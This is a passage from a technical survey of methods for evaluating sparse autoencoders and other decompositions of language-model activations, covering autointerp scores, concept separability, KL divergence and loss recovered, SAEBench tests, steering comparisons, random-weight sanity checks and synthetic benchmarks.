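The language-model judge's drop from 0.84 to 0.75 is probably due to a change of judge, since Claude's agreement with people was about the same in both versions. Fuzzing scores match intruder scores more closely than detection scores do, perhaps because fuzzing also highlights tokens.

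Highlighting also explains much of the off-the-shelf encoder's weakness. The encoder was not trained to use the markers to identify the important token, so it compares whole passages.

For the published version, Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter encoder on highlighted passages from about 300 transcoder latents. This raised its correlation with human judgements from 0.42 to 0.78, as high as a language-model judge's. However, they trained it on latents that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so it may give higher scores to latents that are easy to explain in words. Its scores also correlate with fuzzing scores at 0.87, which makes it less useful as an independent check on explanation scores.

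The scores from the two encoders correlate at only 0.47, so embedding scores are comparable only within the same encoder. Bağcı and colleagues evaluated DUNE on text with the off-the-shelf MiniLM and found that both intruder and embedding scores shift with the threshold for counting a unit as active.

The embedding score also has trouble detecting polysemanticity. Suppose the encoder gives two passages a similarity of 1 if they share a concept and 0 otherwise. For the neuron that responds to Korean and HTTP requests, a new Korean passage matches half of the activating set, so s is 0.5, while an unrelated passage has an s of 0. Every activating passage therefore has a higher s than every non-activating one, and the neuron gets a perfect score of 1. Each subunit would also score 1 after a clean split, so the score would show no improvement. Real encoders are noisier, so splitting may raise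 the score by widening the gap in s between activating and non-activating passages.

### Separating labelled concepts

If the text has labels, an evaluator can do without a judge or an encoder. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure how different a unit's activations are on text from different classes, such as sports news and business news. Let fᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activations on text with label i, for k labels, and let M be the average of these distributions. The concept separability score is

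D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k ),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, in bits. The part in square brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the unit's activations have the same distribution for every label and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A layer's score is the average over its units.

Suppose a unit's activation is always either strong or weak, and it is strong on 90% of sports articles and 10% of business articles. Over both classes, it is strong half the time, so H(M) is 1 bit. Each class has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The divergence is 0.531, and D is √0.531, or 0.73. If the shares were 60% and 40%, the divergence would be only 0.03, but D would be 0.17, because the square root enlarges small differences.

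Fereidouni and colleagues compared SAEs with the original units of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Of the two Gemma SAEs in the table, one has about 16,000 latents, with 116 active at a time, and the other has about 65,000, with 93 active at a time.

| Labels (number of classes) | Gemma, original | Gemma, 16k SAE | Gemma, 65k SAE | DeepSeek, original | DeepSeek, SAE |
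|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| News topics (4) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Encyclopaedia topics (14) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Named entities (7) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The SAEs scored higher than the original units in every comparison, and the wider Gemma SAE scored higher than the narrower one. At the 16k width, an SAE with 285 active latents scored lower than one with 116 on all five sets of labels, which suggests that sparsity helps.

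The 2025 preprint by Fereidouni and colleagues reports exceptions on film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Separability fell from 0.39 with the 16k SAE to 0.22 with the 65k one, close to the original units' 0.18. Reducing the number of active latents from 116 to 55 also lowered the score by 18%. The published paper doesn't use this data set, so its more uniform results may partly reflect the choice of labels.

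A high separability score also does not always mean that a unit is monosemantic, because the formula rewards a unit for telling every class apart. A unit that is strongly active on sports news and equally weakly active on world, business and science news is a nearly ideal sports detector, but it scores only 0.64. Another unit scores 1 because it has a different level of activity for each of the four topics, even though it responds to all of them.

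Fereidouni and colleagues partly correct for this by giving a score of 1 to any unit that is active for only one class. This rule raises the scores of SAE latents but not of units that are seldom exactly zero, such as ordinary neurons and DUNE's subunits. It also gives a 1 to a latent that is active on only a few passages that happen to share a label. Part of the SAEs' lead may therefore come from the rule. The scores do have some practical meaning, since across models and data sets they correlated at 0.77 with how selectively researchers could remove one concept by partly suppressing its activations.

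The labels also limit what the score can detect. A unit that responds to both football results and chess openings can get a perfect score if the labels group both under sports, while a unit that responds to Korean and HTTP requests may look meaningless on English news because neither concept has a label there.

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) covers a wider range of concepts, using 5,000 pairs of stories that GPT-4.1 wrote about 1,000 subjects. The two stories in a pair describe the same subject in contrasting ways. CE-Bench measures how much a latent's average activation differs between the stories, and how much its response to the subject differs from its usual level. Both measures use only the most responsive latent, so an SAE can score well even if its other latents are polysemantic.

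CE-Bench's ranking of 48 SAEs correlated at 0.71 with their explanation-based scores from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. Without a penalty based on sparsity, the correlation was 0.55. Gulko and colleagues chose the size of the penalty to maximise agreement on these same SAEs, so the 0.71 is probably somewhat too high.

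## Testing whether the decomposition preserves and controls the model's behaviour

A unit can look coherent even if the decomposition has damaged the model, or if changing the unit has no effect on the output. To check for these problems, evaluators replace or edit activations while the model runs and measure how its predictions change.

### Measuring the change in predictions

When a decomposition replaces a layer's activations, the model may give different probabilities to the next token. KL divergence measures the difference:

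D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t)),

where P(t) is the original probability of token t, Q(t) is its probability after the replacement, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Original probability P | Probability after replacement Q | P · ln(P/Q) |
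|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| Lyon | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| Rome | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |

The last column adds up to 0.085. "Paris" is still the most likely token, so a test that counted correct guesses would show no change. Swapping the distributions gives D(Q‖P) = 0.092, so their order matters. Evaluators average the divergence over many positions in a text.

The other common measure is loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use a definition equivalent to

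(H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H).

H, H* and H₀ are cross-entropy losses, each the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. H is the original model's loss, H* is the loss when the layer's activations are replaced with their reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when those activations are set to zero.

Suppose H is 3.0 and H* is 3.1. If zeroing the layer's activations raises the loss to 10, loss recovered is 6.9/7, or 99%. If zeroing a less important layer raises the loss only to 3.2, the same 0.1 increase from H to H* gives 0.1/0.2, or 50%. Loss recovered is therefore comparable only between decompositions of the same layer.

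The average loss can also miss changes that KL divergence detects. In the three-token example, if the next word were "Lyon", the loss at that position would fall from 1.61 to 1.20. A decrease like this can offset increases at other positions and leave the average unchanged. KL divergences cannot cancel because they are never negative.

Karvonen and colleagues also put KL divergence on a scale like that of loss recovered. They measure the divergence caused by zeroing the layer, then compute the fraction of it that the reconstruction avoids. They use the reversed order, D(Q‖P). If zeroing made all three tokens equally likely, the divergence would be 0.324, and the reconstruction would score 1 − 0.092/0.324, or 0.72.

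### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

R² weights every direction in a layer by how much it varies, regardless of its effect on the output. Suppose a layer holds two independent quantities with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers use only the second, to choose between "yes" and "no". A decomposition that reproduces the first perfectly and replaces the second with its mean has an R² of 99%, but the model now gives the same answer to every input. A decomposition that reproduces the second and replaces the first with its mean has an R² of 1% and changes no answers. Real layers are less extreme, but small errors in a direction that later layers rely on can still change the model's predictions.

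Perfect preservation is not evidence of meaningful units either. Karvonen and colleagues include a version of PCA that reconstructs every activation exactly because it keeps as many components as the layer has dimensions, but nearly all of those components are active at once. At the other extreme, an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each its own latent. Only one latent would be active at a time, but the decomposition would not explain the activations.

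DUNE's exact sums guarantee zero KL divergence and 100% loss recovered on any text, apart from rounding, but a random split of the weights gives the same guarantee.

Reconstruction error also complicates any test that edits a unit. If the evaluator changes one latent, decodes the result and puts it into the model, the output reflects both the edit and the error. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this:

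h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where h is the original activation, z and z′ are the latents before and after the edit, and D is the decoder matrix. If z′ equals z, the model runs exactly as before. DUNE needs no such correction.

### Tests that use labelled concepts

Karvonen and colleagues used the eight tests in SAEBench to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. One test measures loss recovered, another gives an autointerp score based on detection, and the other six use labelled data.

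| Test | What the evaluator does | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing | Predicts a concept from the k most relevant latents | Texts with and without the concept |
| Feature absorption | Checks whether a concept's main latents miss some instances | The first letter of each token |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes an unwanted cue from a classifier | Texts labelled for two attributes |
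| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes one class and checks the others | Texts that each belong to one of several classes |
| Unlearning | Suppresses one subject and checks others | Text on the subject, other text, and exam questions |
| RAVEL | Changes one attribute of an entity and checks the others | Entities with several known attributes |

In k-sparse probing, the evaluator averages each latent's activation over a text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with a concept and texts without it. A logistic regression on those latents then classifies new texts. SAEBench has 35 of these classification tasks, covering professions, sentiment, languages and other topics.

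With k = 1, high accuracy means that a single latent tracks the concept. As with the separability score, though, the latent may also respond to things the labels don't cover. All the SAEs did better than probing single entries of the residual stream, which gave an accuracy of 0.65, but accuracy differed little between SAE designs.

A latent may also miss part of its concept. If a dictionary has latents for "pig" and "mammal", both should be active on the word "pig", but a sparsity penalty favours a "mammal" latent that stays inactive on pigs, because then only one latent is active. Researchers call this feature absorption. SAEBench measures it with spelling, where a latent for tokens that start with S may be inactive on a few arbitrary S tokens.

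To measure spurious correlation removal (SCR), the evaluator trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier relies partly on gender. The evaluator then sets the latents most closely associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on biographies with all four combinations of profession and gender. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the improvement needed to match a classifier trained on balanced data. If accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, and the classifier trained on balanced data reaches 95%, the score is 15/30, or 0.5.

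For TPP, the evaluator trains a classifier, or probe, for each class and then sets the latents for one class to zero. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the accompanying description requires this reading.) If removing the latents for dentists lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 points and the attorney probe's by 2, the score for that pair is 18 points.

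SCR and TPP set latents to zero because amplifying a few latents can change an output even when the concept is spread over many others. However, both tests measure classifiers that the evaluator trained on the layer's activations, not the language model's own output. A good score shows that the latents separate the concepts, but not that the model uses them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also concludes that researchers should not use either test to evaluate SAEs.

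The unlearning test uses the model's answers. The evaluator selects latents that are often active on biology papers but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The score is the lowest accuracy on questions about dangerous biology among the settings that keep accuracy on other subjects above 99%. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough to be tested on only one of the existing question sets.

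### Changing a city's country but not its language

RAVEL (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone. For example, an evaluator might want the model to place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

1. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and "Tokyo is a city", and encode the activations at "Paris" and "Tokyo" as latents.
2. Copy the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, leaving the others unchanged.
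3. Decode the result, insert it at "Paris", and let the model complete the sentence.
4. Repeat the edit on "People in Paris speak the language".

The edit succeeds if the country completion becomes "Japan" and the language completion remains "French". The cause score measures how often the targeted attribute changes to the new value, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. If the completion changes as intended for 70 of 100 country prompts and stays the same for 80 of 100 language prompts, the disentanglement score is 0.75.

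A method can score 0.5 without disentangling anything, because copying no latents gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, while copying all of them gives roughly the reverse. A supervised method that learned its own directions scored 0.87. Chanin measured 0.706 for an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Its cause score was 0.676, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74. The SAE's overall score was therefore a little over halfway between 0.5 and the supervised result.

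SAEBench's version of RAVEL covers cities and Nobel laureates, and uses only entities and prompts that the model completes accurately. A mask trained on 7,000 labelled examples selects which latents to copy. The score therefore reflects the best selection training could find, which may be better than the one a person would choose from written explanations of the latents.

The isolation score also assumes that the model stores the attributes separately. If the model infers a city's language from its country, even an accurate edit to the country could change the language too and so lower the decomposition's score.

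Different SAEs do best on different SAEBench tests. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly less well than TopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight tests at ordinary sparsity levels. Wider dictionaries had higher loss recovered and autointerp scores, but worse absorption for most designs. RAVEL scores were best with more than 400 latents active at a time, whereas autointerp scores often improved with fewer active latents. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR, possibly because that model represents professions and similar concepts less robustly.

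### Comparison with ordinary probes

Another way to judge a decomposition is to compare it with simpler tools on a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this for probing, in which a small classifier predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences, and ran most of their experiments on Gemma 2 9B.

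The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the original activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. This prevents SAEs from gaining an advantage just because researchers tried many of them and reported the best test result.

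With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUC. SAE probes also gave no average improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in these difficult conditions, because a few clean concepts might protect a probe from overfitting.

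They also often did worse on texts that differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, so it responded much more to the English phrase than to the idea.

The choice of baseline had a large effect. SAE probes that read only a text's last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baselines use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7%. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a more favourable study of SAE classifiers also used last-token baselines.

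SAE latents were more useful for exploring data. One latent for ungrammatical text led the team to suspect errors in CoLA, a standard grammar data set, and the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. Logistic regression also revealed the problem, but the latent agreed with the language models far more often on the sentences with disputed labels.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task in their project notes, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on prompts with jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals) unlike those in the training data. Probes on the original activations performed almost perfectly and the SAE probes did worse, although the team had expected a probe on a few SAE latents to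 pick up fewer accidental patterns. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

### Comparison with prompting and other ways of steering

Steering means changing activations to make a concept appear in the model's output. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods for 500 concepts in two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took the concepts from existing automatic explanations of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent to test. To steer with an SAE, they added a multiple of that latent's direction to the activations.

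For the supervised methods, a language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of them containing the concept. The simplest of these methods, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA fine-tunes the model with less compute by training a small set of added weights.

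A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (½ + 1 + ½), or 1.5. The table also gives each method's AUC for detecting the concept in text. Both columns are averages over the four layers.

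| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching explanation | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a better detector than the latent whose explanation matched the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor explanations account for at least part of the SAEs' weakness. But word counts did almost as well as the better latents, so success on this detection test doesn't require understanding the concept.

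Good detection also did not guarantee good steering. The latents chosen for detection steered no better than the others, and the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A direction can distinguish texts that contain a concept even if the model does not use that direction to produce the concept.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the fraction of a post's tokens on which it was active and looked for tags that this fraction predicted well. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little direct effect on the output, then kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum.

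Steering with these latents in Gemma 2 9B scored about 0.6 on several forums, matching the score AxBench reported for LoRA, though prompting was still better. A random sample of 100 latents with their original explanations largely reproduced AxBench's poor result. Filtering latents by their effect on the output helped only modestly, so latents that matched a topic in the input usually also promoted it in the output.

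This is good evidence that some SAE latents control the model's behaviour effectively, but not that a typical latent does. The procedure kept only the clearest matches, and the topics were easier than AxBench's concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them.

In another 2026 study, steering worked better on the original activations than on SAE latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues report scores from CLaS-Bench, a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. However, the two versions edited different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

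### Useless for a task or wrong about the model

An SAE that loses these comparisons is a poor choice for the task, but its latents may still describe the model correctly. A probe on the original activations can use everything in the layer, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it is trained on labels for the exact concept being tested. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a small advantage. In steering, prompting has an advantage because developers trained the model to follow instructions.

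*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tests accuracy more directly by comparing an SAE with a supervised dictionary, which is built from labels for the concepts that matter in a particular task. If the supervised dictionary supports precise edits and the SAE does not, the SAE has probably missed or mixed up those concepts. If neither does, the layer or the choice of concepts may be the problem. The comparison requires knowing which concepts the task involves, so it works only for tasks that researchers already understand well.

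A steering test can fail because a latent's explanation is wrong, even if the decomposition is right. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A steering test based on that explanation would have failed even though the latent tracked a clear concept.

The opposite error is to conclude that a decomposition is right because an edit worked. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how an edit can change the output through a route the model does not normally use. For example, suppose a layer outputs two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is 1 when a sentence is positive and −1 when it is negative, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use b, which is always 0 on real text.

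Suppose a decomposition gives the direction (1, 1) as the unit for sentiment. Its activation tracks sentiment because a does. To make a negative sentence positive, the evaluator changes the activation (−1, 0) along (1, 1) until its component in that direction matches that of a positive sentence, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). Entry b is now 1, so the output changes, and the edit appears to show that the model uses this unit for sentiment.

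Editing *a* alone would have no effect, and checking real text would show that *b* never changes. Either test would reveal that the edit created a new route to the output. An edit that has no effect can also mislead, because a model may have two routes to the same answer. Switching off a unit on one route may then change nothing even though the model normally uses that unit, and the evaluator has to switch off both routes to see the effect.

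## Testing the metrics with random baselines and known answers

Suppose two SAEs have autointerp scores of 0.79 and 0.80. The difference means little if an SAE with random weights scores 0.69, if the same SAE can score 0.78 on one run and 0.80 on the next, or if the score doesn't rise when a dictionary comes closer to the concepts the model represents. Researchers have tested the metrics for each of these problems.

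### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on randomized versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version had its initial weights, from before training. In two others, the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one case keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). As a control, they used the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the model received no consistent information about the text.

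Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents per SAE and scored them by fuzzing, which tests whether the right tokens are marked. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Explained variance also did little to separate trained models from random ones. The gap in autointerp scores was wider on the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, in which autointerp scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

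A random network can give such results because it still treats each token consistently. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum with the same sparse coefficients but new directions. An SAE can recover those directions, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they did not establish which effect matters more.

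They did find a measure that separates the two kinds of model. For each latent, they computed how its total activation divides among distinct tokens and took the entropy of that distribution. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random models, whose latents remained tied to one or a few tokens. But high entropy alone does not indicate quality, because the control with random token vectors also had high entropy, as would a latent that responds to eight unrelated words.

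A latent that responds to one token is monosemantic, so a high autointerp score for such a latent is accurate even in a random model. The score measures how easily someone can describe a latent, and random models have latents that are easy to describe. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found concepts the model learned. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction and don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random models do.

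### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained three restricted versions alongside each ordinary SAE:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active.
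- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change. Training adjusts the directions and the thresholds for activation.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

The abstract reports that these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on autointerp (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The three baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The causal editing test is RAVEL, in which an edit makes the model place Paris in Japan. The table shows averages over three seeds for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 latents active at a time.

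| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder nearly matches it on probing but scores close to 0.5 on causal editing, which a method can get without disentangling anything. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on causal editing but scores 0.06 lower on probing.

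The high autointerp score also needs careful interpretation, because it came from the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder could learn freely. Autointerp depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so freezing the encoder is a more direct test. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Autointerp therefore did detect random activation patterns, although some of these patterns are evidently easy to describe.

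The "soft-frozen" constraint is also looser than its name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to that direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly at right angles to any given concept, so a latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent's allowed region containing a given concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out an exact match but still allows substantial overlap.

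Their results suggest that this freedom matters. Causal editing scored 0.56 with fixed directions drawn uniformly at random. It scored 0.68 when the directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their starting values, 0.71 at 0.9 and 0.73 at 0.8. The metric responds to learning, but a small amount of learning raises it to the level of a fully trained SAE, so it can't show whether the directions are accurate.

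The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing on layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, so the metric couldn't have separated them from the baselines there. Probing separated them better on layer 19, where the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.81 and the best baseline scored 0.76.

The team also compared images that activated latents of SAEs others had trained on four layers of CLIP, a vision model, with images that activated latents of completely random SAEs. At layers 3 and 9, some trained latents showed clearer concepts than the random ones. At layers 5 and 7, many trained latents were also ambiguous. The team inspected the images by eye and didn't score them, so the comparison doesn't show whether image metrics are better than text metrics at detecting random units.

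### What the baselines leave open

The results are a problem for the metrics more than for SAEs, as Korznikov and colleagues say. If a partly random SAE gets nearly the same score as a trained one, we can't conclude from the score that the trained one found real concepts, though it may have.

There is also evidence that trained SAEs are better. They had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, higher probing scores in 21 and higher causal editing scores in 20. With only three seeds per version, some real differences would have been hard to detect.

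Another defence is that a dictionary might represent concepts well through groups of latents, even if single latents are unreliable. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting a probe use five latents and concluded that the baselines were still close, but the results are mixed. With five latents, the gap between the trained JumpReLU SAE and the best baseline grew from 0.002 to 0.053 on layer 12 but shrank from 0.077 to 0.042 on layer 19. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents work only in groups would not support those uses.

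Harsher baselines give a clearer result. Chanin made two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope SAE. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so each latent was active at the right times but added the wrong direction to the output. In the other, he randomized all the weights and set the threshold so that about as many latents were active as in the original.

| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
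|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents, 113 data sets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fully random SAE did worse on every test, so the metrics can detect a dictionary that has learned nothing. But its scores of 0.694 for autointerp and 0.745 for probing could be mistaken for those of a weak but working SAE. Reporting 0.79 without the random score beside it makes the SAE look better than it is.

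Shuffling the decoder shows which part of an SAE each test examines. Probing and autointerp don't use the decoder, so they can't detect wrong directions, while the three tests that remove or edit latents can. An evaluation of an SAE therefore needs at least one test of each kind. A method such as DUNE has no separate decoder to shuffle, so the corresponding baseline is a random split of each neuron's weights.

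### Synthetic data with known concepts

Random baselines show what score to expect without any learning, but not whether a higher score means a more accurate dictionary. To test that, researchers invent a set of concept directions, add up a few of them to make each artificial activation vector, and check whether an SAE recovers the directions.

Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and set the number of active latents to the correct value. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8.

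| SAE type | Recovered, all concepts equally common | Recovered, a few common and many rare |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three weaker types explained about 67% of the variance in the first setting and 71% in the second, yet found almost none of the concepts. In the second setting, the SAEs found the most common concepts and missed nearly all the rare ones. Rare concepts have little effect on a reconstruction score because they contribute little to the total variance.

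Concepts interfere with each other unusually strongly in this test. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so 20 active concepts together produce interference of about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45 of a typical concept's strength. TopK recovered almost everything in the first setting, so the task was possible, but the other types might do better with less interference.

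*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, which reduces the interference to about 0.2. Some concepts are common but most are rare, and some tend to occur together. About two-thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a concept such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has concepts.

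The mean correlation coefficient pairs each latent with a different true direction and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. F1 measures whether a latent is active at the same times as its concept. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the concept is present 90% of the times the latent is active, and the latent is active 60% of the times the concept is present, F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.72.

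The best SAEs, the Matryoshka type, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. The concepts in this test are directions in activation space by construction, which rules out a common explanation for poor SAE results, that real concepts may not be directions.

The Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed best but scored poorly on both F1 and the match to the true directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same concepts in fewer dimensions, it explained more variance but recovered the concepts less well. It had apparently learned to use the accidental overlaps between directions. In the DINOv2 comparison, the Matching Pursuit SAE had the highest C-Score of any SAE and one of the best reconstructions, but neither score could have revealed such a problem.

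### How far synthetic results transfer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results carry over to language models because their synthetic data reproduces five patterns researchers had already seen in those models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite weaker reconstruction, and SAE probes perform worse than ordinary ones. This is reasonable support, but all five patterns were known in advance, and nobody knows the right settings for the synthetic data. They acknowledge that they had to guess how many concepts a model has, how much those concepts overlap and how strongly they are correlated.

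They describe the benchmark as a lower bound because an SAE that fails under favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed on a real model. Success on synthetic data, however, doesn't imply success on a real model. The TopK SAE was by far the best in the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, but on Gemma its partly random versions came as close to the fully trained version as those of other SAE types did. Failure is informative only if the synthetic task is no harder than the real one, which depends on the settings guessed for the synthetic data.

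The ranking of SAE types can change even on the same benchmark. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka was the best of the types they tried, though they did not try TopK. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the benchmark, TopK came first of four types and Matryoshka came last. At 20 active latents, the average similarity between each true direction and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different scores, and either could explain the change in ranking.

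Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, show how the design of synthetic data can determine which method scores best. A language model's readout is the final matrix that turns activations into a score for each token, and it amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the token scores as an equal error in the second. An SAE trained on the token scores will therefore concentrate on the first direction. Xiao and Wilson propose removing the amplification before training, which loses no information about the scores.

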